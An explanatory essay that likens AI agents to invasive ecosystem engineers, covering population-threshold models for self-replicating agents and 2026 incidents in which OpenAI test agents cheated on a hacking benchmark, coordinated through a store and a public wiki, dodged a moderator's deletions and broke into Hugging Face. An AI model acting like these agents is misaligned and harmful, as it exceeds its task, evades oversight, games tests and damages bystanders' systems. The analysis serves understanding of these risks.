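| 0.5 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.89 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.75 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With half a unit of invaders, each patch of engineered ground fails to replace itself, and the population dies out. Just above 0.89, each patch slightly more than replaces itself, and the population grows, at first slowly and then faster, until it runs short of habitat to convert and settles at 8. The middle state is therefore an establishment threshold, a population size below which an invader dies out and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. (The units are arbitrary. If each stood for a thousand mussels, the threshold would be about 890.)

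The figure of 0.89 applies to invaders that already have a matching amount of engineered habitat. Newcomers usually have less, so they need greater numbers. When Gonzalez and colleagues started the model with half a unit of engineered habitat, one unit of invaders died out, two units succeeded after a delay, and four succeeded quickly.

### Sudden jumps

The fixed-rate model allows mild invasions, but when invaders help one another, any invader that settles permanently takes at least half of the residents' habitat, whatever the values of c, δ and ρ. With the numbers above, an invasion can last only if c is at least 0.045. (The general condition is that c must be at least 4δ(1 + δ/ρ)/T².) A lasting invasion leaves the residents with 5 of their 10 units when c is 0.045, 2.5 when it is 0.06, and 1 when it is 0.125.

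After a small rise in c, the uninvaded state is still stable, so an invasion still requires enough invaders to arrive. The number needed falls as c rises, from 4.4 units at c = 0.045 to 2.2 at 0.06 and 0.89 at 0.125. Residents could therefore see no change while this threshold falls, then lose most of their habitat to a group of invaders no larger than earlier groups that had failed.

Fast breeding can work against the invader. In one narrow range of conditions, Gonzalez and colleagues found that an invader multiplying at a rate of 5 coexisted with the residents, while one multiplying at 20 used up their habitat so quickly that it died out. They suggest this might explain some cases in which an established invader crashes for no obvious reason, as zebra mussels sometimes do, but they found few such crashes among engineers.

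### Long lags

Growth is slow near the threshold because each patch of engineered habitat barely replaces itself. An invader can therefore stay scarce for a long time and then increase quickly with no change in its surroundings or its own biology.

Long delays, often lasting decades, are common in real invasions. Biologists found the Asian mussel *Musculista senhousia* on the Pacific coast of North America in the mid-1960s, but it did not become abundant until the early 1980s. By 1995 it had reached 170,000 per square metre, the highest density recorded for the species. Gonzalez and colleagues cite this mussel as an example of a lag but do not claim that engineering caused it. A lag may also occur because small populations have trouble finding mates, conditions do not suit them yet, or they need time to adapt. Biologists cannot tell from the length of a lag which of these causes produced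 it.

The model can also produce an invasion in two steps. If a few invaders arrive where some engineered habitat already exists, their population quickly fills that habitat, then stalls just above the threshold before growing rapidly again. Someone who started counting during the stall would see a small, steady population and might reasonably conclude that it was harmless.

The harm can also lag behind the engineering. For 20 years, grazing by introduced cattle in New Mexico kept young cottonwoods from growing up. The old trees were still standing, so little seemed wrong at first. Later, woodpeckers had too few trees to store food in, and their previously stable population declined dramatically.

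### Failed arrivals that help the next one

A group that dies out may leave behind some engineered habitat, which lowers the threshold for the next group. In an example from Gonzalez and colleagues, one unit of invaders failed when it started with half a unit of engineered habitat, but a hundredth of a unit succeeded when it started with five units of habitat.

If each failed invasion altered the habitat a little, an eleventh attempt would have a better chance than the first, so a record of ten failures could make the next attempt look less likely to succeed than it is. The same caution would apply to AI systems that escaped and were stopped but left lasting changes in shared infrastructure, if such systems have a threshold of this kind at all.

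Failed attempts add up only if they come faster than the engineered habitat decays. In the example, half the habitat decays in about 0.7 units of time, so an attempt made long after the previous one would gain almost nothing from it. Gonzalez and colleagues predict this effect but do not document a case of it. They suggest that it could explain some invasions that succeeded after many failures, and imagine a shellfish that finally colonises a muddy bed on the shells of earlier colonists.

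### What the equations leave out

The model leaves out chance, which matters a great deal to small populations. A group above the threshold could die in a bad winter, and one below it could survive by luck, so the real threshold is more like a range over which the odds of survival improve. The model also leaves out space, so it cannot show a species crossing the threshold in one dense cluster while remaining rare everywhere else, as zebra mussels might. Gonzalez and colleagues note that it leaves out evolution and assumes engineered habitat decays at the same rate however many invaders there are.

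The squared relation is also an assumption, and cheatgrass does not follow it. Bradley and colleagues found that land with less than 1% cheatgrass cover burned no more often than land with none. At 1–5% cover, 13% of the land had burned, and higher cover brought no significant further increase. Doubling cover from 10% to 20% would therefore change the risk of fire little, whereas a squared relation would quadruple it. (Many of the measurements came from dry years, so some places with low cover may have had more grass by the time they burned.) A curve that rises steeply and then levels off could still produce a threshold, but probably at very low cover. Cheatgrass might not need to cross that threshold anyway, since it can live in unburned sagebrush, whereas the invader in the model can live only in habitat that it or its predecessors have altered.

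The lack of measurements is probably the biggest obstacle to using the model for prediction. Gonzalez and colleagues found few estimates of how fast engineered habitat decays or returns to its original state, partly because people have rarely eradicated an established invader and then observed the habitat. The results are sensitive to this rate. If δ in the example were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.89 to 2.2 units of invaders, and the residents would keep 2.8 units of habitat instead of 1. If δ were above about 2.4, no invasion could last.

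Real rates vary by far more than that, even within one species. In fresh water that is poor in calcium, more than 99% of the shell material from zebra mussels and similar shellfish may disappear in a year, but shells can last for very long periods where there is little wear or dissolution. A mussel species' old shells could therefore help it for a long time in one lake but disappear too quickly to do so in another.

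## Whether AI systems spread and reshape their surroundings as invaders do

Cheatgrass and zebra mussels keep altering new places because their numbers keep growing. AI could repeat this pattern only if the number of AI systems also kept growing. AI systems could set up more systems by themselves, or people could keep installing them because it is profitable. These two kinds of growth have different limits, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

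### A critical number of agents

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask what would determine whether a group of AI agents that adds members without permission dies out or keeps growing. They call their answer a toy theory, meant to make assumptions explicit, and do not claim that it predicts real numbers.

In each round, a group of N agents makes one joint attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds an average of κ new agents for every existing one. Meanwhile the group loses a fraction μ of its members, because they run out of computing budget, lose access or someone shuts them down. If a round lasts a time τ, then

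τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ),

so the group grows when κ × p(N) is greater than μ and shrinks when it is smaller.

If the agents worked separately, each with the same chance of success, that chance would not depend on N. Ten agents and ten thousand would share the same fate, and only more capable agents could turn decline into growth. Collaboration makes the size of the group matter. Crawley and Tanaka treat the task as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, in which a larger group can explore more branches and share what it finds. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths, so deeper searches quickly become expensive, and success rises with N ever more slowly:

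p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−g)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents. The exponent g combines how much useful work extra agents contribute with how much that work improves the odds of success. With g = 0.2, doubling the number of agents cuts the group's chance of failure by about 13%.

The critical population is the size at which additions balance losses:

N_crit = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/g)

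Suppose that a group of ten agents succeeds one time in ten, loses 20% of its members per round (μ = 0.2), and grows by half its current size with each success (κ = 0.5). The group then needs a success rate of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to stay the same size. With g = 0.2, the critical size is 10 × (0.9/0.6)^5, or about 76.

| Agents | Chance of success | Expected additions per round | Expected losses per round | Change |
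|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2 | −15% |
| 30 | 0.28 | 4.2 | 6 | −6% |
| 76 | 0.40 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 50.6 | 40 | +5% |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 321 | 200 | +12% |

This is an establishment threshold like the zebra mussel's, except that the mussels cross theirs by altering the lake bed. Crawley and Tanaka's equation does not include habitat. Its agents change nothing around them and never run short of anything, so the model covers whether an invader spreads but not what it does to residents.

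The threshold of 76 agents is also very sensitive to the exponent g. Halving g to 0.1 raises the threshold to 577, and halving g again raises it to about 33,000. Crawley and Tanaka estimated g from results that OpenAI published for groups of one, four and sixteen agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, g was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did, which would put the threshold in the example between about 3,600 and 110 million agents. On a test of difficult web searches, g was between 0.113 and 0.328, which would put the threshold between 34 and about 360. Each estimate rests on three data points, and neither test measured whether agents could add members to their group, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the results only as a check that their curve is not obviously wrong.

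Under some equally reasonable assumptions, the threshold disappears. If all the agents must report through a channel with limited capacity, extra agents eventually contribute nothing, and the success rate may level off below what the group needs, in which case groups of every size shrink. If crowding makes big groups less effective, groups can grow only when their size is between a lower and an upper limit (761 and 2,610 agents in one of the paper's examples).

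The constant loss rate looks like the weakest assumption. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that large models are so expensive to store and run that the covert spread of a current one would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Large groups would presumably attract more attention than small ones. The group of 1,000 in the table adds 32% per round, so it would shrink if its size raised its losses from 20% to 35%.

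Averages make growth look easier than it is. The whole group succeeds or fails together, so at 76 agents it grows by 30% with probability 0.4 and shrinks by 20% with probability 0.6. After five rounds with the expected two successes, 76 agents would shrink to about 66, even if their odds stayed the same. With those odds, the average stays at 76 only because a few lucky groups grow much larger.

Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. Their safest conclusion is that tests on a small group of agents cannot show that a larger group of the same agents would die out, so they want developers to enlarge agent populations gradually. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

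### Spreading without evolving

The agents in this model never change. A group could grow from 76 to a million, and the last agent would be no harder to remove than the first. Many warnings about AI as an invader also assume that AI systems would adapt as they spread, the way pests do.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made that case in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, concerns "evolvable AI", AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control which variants reproduce. In their "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They report that open settings reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception,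 even among very simple digital organisms.

They do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers selected animals for traits that left people in control of the animals' reproduction, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could weaken their control over it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

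The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered in the same journal in July that AI is domesticated and has not gone feral. He makes the argument at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents and tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce new versions.

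Boudry also does not accept that control has lapsed when thousands of users copy and modify openly available models. Dog breeds and medieval crops also came from countless people with different tastes, without central direction. Some users may select AI for addictiveness or for attacking computers. Boudry agrees that this can do harm, but attributes it to human aims such as profit, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive.

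Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that host them, though this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The philosopher Boudry counters in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by their outward traits for millennia without knowing anything about genetics.

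Boudry has the stronger argument about the present. Müller and colleagues concede that evolution did not produce the self-copying they cite, and Hintze explains that copying alone would not start evolution, because exact copies of a model's file give selection no variation to act on. Hintze also tested very small language models that rebuild their offspring by training them. In one line, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the others had fatal errors. A version with harmless padding in its code did pass on a harmless change, so inheritance is possible in principle. For large models, however, reproducing by training offspring remains technically and economically infeasible.

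Boudry's case is weaker on future AI. He notes that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control, but a chess program can only move pieces, unlike an AI agent, which can run software. He also expects feral AI to appear at some point, by accident or because somebody releases it, and predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. That seems plausible, though it rests on analogy. Both sides want to prevent self-replicating agents from running loose, so they are close on policy and differ mainly on urgency. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, and Boudry objects that it neglects the benefits people lose when a technology is held back.

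Neither side settles whether AI could harm people by altering their habitat. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that an efficient self-replicating AI would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, but that would be ordinary competition. Domesticated animals can still be ecosystem engineers, like the cattle that deprived New Mexico's woodpeckers of their trees.

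### Getting what the market pays for

Selection under human control can also produce results that nobody wanted. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty AI agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rule or learned whether its answers were right.

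In one market, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt after five rounds. Across ten runs, average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving instructions included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%. When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy drifted upwards, so rewording the instructions did not cause the fall in accuracy.

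The agents became less accurate because the market charged for tokens, and this model gets more sums right when it writes out its working. The market therefore selected against accuracy, even though it did not price accuracy itself. This complicates Boudry's view that the harms of domesticated AI come from human intentions. People wrote the rule that caused the harm, but a buyer who used it to save money might still have wanted correct answers.

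The experiment differs greatly from a real market, as Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge. A customer would soon notice that nine in ten sums were wrong. The result matters more for work that nobody checks or that harms someone other than the buyer. A firm that selects agents because they are cheap and fast may never learn how they affect websites or software projects it does not own.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking of every deployed system whether it could become a lineage. They would check whether it can create new instances, pass on lasting traits, vary them, face selection and act on the outside world. The agents in the simulated market had inheritance, variation and selection, but the researchers' program made each new agent, and the agents could only submit answers. A company that keeps its most profitable agents and copies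 their instructions could supply much of what was missing without any AI system escaping.

### Surroundings rebuilt for machines

Even when people spread AI because it is profitable, its surroundings can still affect how many AI systems there are, through what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can do its job, and it is often easier to build a suitable space than a more capable robot. Floridi's example is the dishwasher. People built a box around a simple mechanism and arranged the racks, and often the plates, to suit it, so the machine doesn't have to scrub plates at a sink as a person would. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), he worries that people may reshape more and more of the world in this way and then have to adapt to the result.

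Enveloping, or rebuilding surroundings to suit AI agents, could create the feedback missing from the model in which an indifferent AI gets no benefit from changing its surroundings. If rebuilt surroundings make agents more useful, people will run more agents, and more owners will have a reason to rebuild theirs.

Some of this rebuilding has started. In 2025 OpenAI and other companies promoted AGENTS.md, a file that gives coding agents instructions for a software project, separate from the README file meant for people. By that December, according to the Linux Foundation, more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it. In early 2026 the internet company Cloudflare began to offer its customers' web pages to agents as plain formatted text, without the layout that human readers see. Google previewed WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a website offer functions for agents to use directly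 instead of clicking through its pages. The evidence from workplaces is thinner, but in 2025 Microsoft introduced a way for companies to give agents their own identities in the systems that control staff access.

All these changes suit agents, but they do not show that people have lost anything. The README and the ordinary web page are still there, so the changes so far look more like adding habitat for agents than destroying habitat for people. People would start to lose habitat if owners stopped maintaining the versions meant for people, for example by closing a telephone line or letting a website decay because most customers now send agents. Cars are a worrying precedent, because cities rebuilt streets to suit them, which made driving more useful and often made walking harder.

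The other half of the feedback, that adapting to agents brings in more of them, also lacks evidence. Counting the projects that have adapted does not show that adapting brought in more agents than would have come anyway. Similarly, cheatgrass seemed to depend on fire until researchers checked whether the grass or the fire had come first.

If the feedback is real, it could have a commercial threshold. Suppose adapting a shop's website costs $1,000 a year and each visit by an agent brings in 50 cents of extra profit. The owner would lose money by adapting for fewer than 2,000 visits a year, and agents are less useful while few shops have adapted. A company that serves many websites can lower this threshold by offering the conversion to all of them at once. Because the threshold depends on costs and sales, the number of agents required to reach it may not be close to Crawley and Tanaka's critical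 population.

### Who the engineer is

In each of these examples, a person or a company decided to make the change, which raises the question of whether the ecosystem engineer is the AI system or the firm that builds or deploys it. Either could qualify, because ecosystem engineering requires no intent. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, and Boudry thinks the question is misleading. The answer makes no difference to the plants that lost their ground to beet fields.

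It can be hard to identify which AI system is the engineer. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler's description of systems of dozens of models, each called up for a brief task, with no lasting entity that unites them. Crawley and Tanaka deal with this by counting a controlling program and its helpers as one agent. That works for calculations, but it does not identify who could decide to stop.

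For most AI in use in 2026, the firm seems to fit the role of ecosystem engineer better than the AI system does, and its agents play roughly the part that cattle play for a rancher. The AI system is more fully the engineer when it adds to its own numbers or alters things its operators did not ask it to touch, as happened in some of the 2026 incidents.

The limits on the damage depend on whether AI agents spread by themselves or a firm deploys them. A self-spreading population shrinks when people remove agents faster than it adds them. A firm's agents disappear when they stop making money, or when a court or regulator makes the firm withdraw them, a form of control that doesn't work on beavers. But removing a firm's agents one by one achieves little while the firm still profits from replacing them.

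Treating the firm that runs an AI system as the engineer also affects whether "does not compete" is still true. The system may have no use for a publisher's readers, but the firm may want them. Some apparent cases of indifferent harm are then ordinary business rivalry. Others look more like pollution, where the firm gains nothing from the damage and does not pay for it. These cases are the closest match to the beetles under the beaver's pond.

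AI systems can also change faster than invading species. A firm can change the behaviour of a million agents overnight with a single update, so the engineering rate could jump while the number of agents stayed the same. The firm could reverse the update the next day, but any changes the agents had already made to their surroundings would remain.

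## What AI agents and automated traffic are doing to the open web and open-source software

In 2026, AI agents working on assigned tasks damaged systems belonging to people uninvolved in those tasks. In May and June, OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These are probably the closest real cases of harm from AI with an unrelated goal. Two slower changes, the growth of automated web traffic and of machine-written contributions to software projects, affect many more people.

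### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a piece of practice software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw the agents had to use did not allow an attack. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

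The agents soon learned to produce the flags without attacking anything, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. On either account, Hugging Face was a bystander that held something the agents thought would help them. The scoring program did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

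The clearest change to a shared system happened inside OpenAI, whose agents fetched software from an internal store called Artifactory. From May, some of them also left messages for one another there, although OpenAI meant them to work alone. By 4 July their activity had overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

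The board helped later agents roughly as old shells help young zebra mussels settle. One agent's notes saved the next one work, and together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. But OpenAI launched all the agents, including new batches on 10 and 11 July. In the ecological model's terms, the altered store raised the engineering rate, while OpenAI set the number of engineers.

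At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and took full control of at least one. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists what they reached, including five customer datasets, internal passwords and keys, a database and some of the company's source code. Agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users. This matters because an altered file could have spread to everyone who downloaded it. As far as anyone has found, the agents intruded on shared infrastructure without changing what most people got from it.

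Hugging Face still had to respond to an attacker it could not identify. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It then quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some training.

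Investigating the attack was also expensive. METR's team had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits to run AI models. A small organisation attacked in the same way could not have paid for that.

### Did the agents do what they had been trained to do?

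The computer scientist Vishal Misra and other sceptics think so, and OpenAI's own account lends them considerable support. During one training run for the model mainly responsible, complex forms of cheating became more common, and the training reinforced them. OpenAI also believes that the agents tended to contact one another because it had trained models to work in teams. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls cut the model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

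Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them noted in their written reasoning that doing so was outside their task. One held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as permission. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the group from transferring private data.

These accounts are compatible. OpenAI's training produced a tendency to cheat, and the agents applied it to a target that nobody had chosen. The sceptics are right that this does not require a machine with ambitions, and The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Their reading also gives some grounds for optimism. If instructions and controls can cut the tendency a hundredfold, the developer has far more influence over the engineering rate than anyone has over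 a beaver's. But the developer has to use that influence, and OpenAI had not done so in July.

### Thirteen thousand edits in a week

The wiki is a better example of ecosystem engineering, although much less was at stake. DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for software developers. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that it is based in Graz, Austria. The site was almost dormant, with about 20 edits over the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

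*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes AI agents that left one another answers, apparently while doing research tasks with a time limit. They began posting on DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. At that rate, they made about as many edits every 15 minutes as the wiki had received in the previous ten years.

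The moderator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June the agents noticed this and began making backup copies whose names started with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July. Counts of the total number of posts range from 13,400 to roughly 17,000.

This changed the habitat in the ecological sense. The agents' pages remained useful to other agents after the agents that wrote them had finished their tasks, and the agents took nothing from the wiki's readers. The human moderator's deletions acted as the reversion rate, δ, the speed at which engineered habitat decays. The agents made the ZZZ copies to slow that decay because they needed their notes to survive, not because they were trying to drive out the wiki's human users.

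Few people lost anything, because few were using the site. A wiki also normally keeps earlier versions of its pages, which makes this kind of damage much easier to undo than a flooded forest. Researchers rebuilt the agents' deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI disputes that the episode amounts to hacking, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The moderator cleaned up the wiki, and OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge until September that it had failed to disclose the episode.

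Volunteers who trace such activity have found signs of it on at least 14 websites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports close to 30 edits on one of them, a chemistry teacher's class wiki. But most finds are only a few posts, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that much of this is unconfirmed.

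OpenAI calls the posts "agent spam". According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company accepts that they may alter information on other people's sites and leave those people to clean up. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. In many of the newly reported cases, the agents had visited databases and websites that were already public. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Jack Cable, one of the researchers who found intrusions on government sites, calling them "quite limited, quite rudimentary". He was more worried that they happened at all. One agent had only been looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s, and it started testing for security flaws when it ran into obstacles.

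The Hugging Face incident is the most severe case OpenAI has found so far, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. OpenAI is still working backwards through earlier months, so the number of known cases will probably rise.

### Using a server or changing a site

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites for OpenAI's agents and found that they had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries (Greig, 2026, in *Wikimedia Foundation*). The agents also tried to edit Wikipedia, but none of those edits reached the public. Attempts to use Wikimedia's note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites failed too.

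The traffic might have contributed to an outage in May at the query service for Wikidata, a free database of facts. Half of outside queries timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to the incident log cited in Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Wikimedia does not claim to know how much of the outage the agents caused.

If the agents did cause it, this was resource use and not ecosystem engineering, because they only took up server capacity that other people wanted. Asking what would happen if the traffic stopped is a practical way to tell resource use from habitat change online.

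| Effect | Type | If the traffic stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or failed queries on a busy server | Resource use | Service would recover |
| Hours that volunteers spend reading worthless reports | Resource use | They would lose no more hours |
| Agents' pages on a wiki | Habitat change | The pages would stay until somebody deleted them |
| A login wall around pages that used to be open | Habitat change | The wall would stay until the owner removed it |
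| A software project that refuses code from strangers | Habitat change | The project would stay closed until its maintainers reopened it |

Resource use can do serious damage. Wikimedia says its staff increasingly have to clean up after AI agents, and that smaller sites may lack the money or people to investigate. Greig notes that on the day Wikimedia published its findings, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in an interview that people should put up with some harm in return for what AI offers. Even if the benefits outweigh the harm overall, the people who clean up may not be the ones who benefit.

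### Crawlers, and the walls people build against them

Most automated traffic comes from programs working as intended. Search engines have relied on crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages, since the 1990s. AI companies now use them to gather training material and to look things up for their users.

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth used to download its images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots made about 35% of page views but accounted for 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures count traffic in the same way, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. People tend to read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those close to its readers. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which Wikimedia has to serve from its main data centres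 at greater expense. In October 2026 the foundation still reported large increases in bandwidth from bots.

All of this is resource use, which money can offset. Wikipedia remains open to everyone, but Wikimedia sells high-volume access to its content through a separate service. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the customers.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation said that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year. It blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions without sending people to Wikipedia, along with younger people's preference for video. A chatbot that takes readers from an encyclopedia is an ordinary competitor. But the foundation fears that fewer visits will eventually mean fewer volunteer editors and donors, in which case competition for readers would also change the encyclopedia that everyone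 uses. The fall in page views does not show that editors have left.

Habitat change begins when website owners respond to crawlers by restricting access. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) measured part of this response in C4, a large collection of web text used to train AI. It examined robots.txt files, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. Within about a year, new requests of this kind covered roughly 5% of the text in C4, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources.

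These percentages overstate what people lost, since a robots.txt file doesn't affect people reading a page in a browser. Blocked archives are a clearer loss. In August 2025 the discussion site Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old versions of web pages, from saving most of its site. It said AI companies had been taking its posts from the archive. Historians who had nothing to do with the crawlers will have fewer records of what people wrote on Reddit in 2026.

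Reddit built the barrier itself, and it had a commercial reason to do so because it sells AI companies access to its posts. Calling the crawlers the engineers would therefore be too simple, though Reddit might not have acted without them. Similarly, a farmer might fence off a pond because deer keep visiting it, and so shut out other animals too.

The crawlers do not benefit from the barriers either. Cheatgrass makes its surroundings more flammable and then gains some ground after fires, whereas each new login wall leaves crawlers with less to collect. That should limit the damage, but barriers most reliably stop the crawlers that identify themselves and obey robots.txt, while those that pose as human visitors may keep their access. Site owners then have a reason to build stronger barriers, which inconvenience people more. Wikimedia has asked AI companies to make their systems easy to identify,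 which would help because a site could then block one crawler without inconveniencing everyone else.

### Bug reports and code that volunteers have to read

Anyone may read, use and change the code of open-source software. Much of this software depends on a few maintainers, often unpaid, who check what strangers send them. AI has made it very easy to write a plausible bug report or code change, but checking one still takes a person's time.

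The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer tool built into a huge number of devices. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws, spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in January 2026 that the share of genuine reports had fallen from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. He had earlier estimated that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour.

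On those figures, maintainers once spent at least ten hours combined reading about seven reports to find one real flaw. By 2025 they had to read 20 reports, which took at least 30 hours.

AI seems to explain only part of this. In mid-2025 Stenberg judged about a fifth of incoming reports to be "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text. Removing them would have raised the share of genuine reports from 5% to only about 6%. He may have failed to recognize AI writing in some of the other bad reports, but people were also writing poor reports themselves.

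At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws. The hours its maintainers had lost to careless reports were resource use, while ending the rewards was a modest habitat change. Careful researchers could still report flaws, but they lost a source of income. The decision was aimed at people who had used AI to write reports in the hope of a reward, so none of these effects required an AI system with a goal of its own.

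By April 2026, Stenberg was saying that there was less slop and that many of the reports he received were very good. Better AI had made the work more worthwhile, but he was still spending hours a day on it.

AI tools also bring considerable benefits to open-source projects. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher who had run AI tools over curl's code sent the project a list of possible faults that led to about 50 fixes. In early 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that an AI model had found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Everyone who uses the software gains from such fixes, although the maintainers do the extra work. A count of the hours maintainers lose is therefore misleading unless it also includes the flaws they repaired.

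Code contributions raise the same problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that more machine-written code need not mean worse code. But the company employs both the people who write the code and the people who review it, whereas a volunteer project cannot order anyone to review more.

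Some projects have restricted contributions instead. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes software for shared online whiteboards, began automatically closing code changes proposed by outsiders because so many were poor and machine-written. Its founder described the policy as temporary. Anyone can still read tldraw's code, but a newcomer with a good fix has a harder time getting it accepted. This can also make it harder for newcomers to become maintainers, since sending in small fixes is a common way to start.

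Wikipedia has taken a narrower approach by banning the use of AI to write or rewrite articles. Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation* describes how large numbers of machine-written drafts burdened Wikipedia's volunteers before the ban. People may still write articles themselves, but somebody has to enforce the ban.

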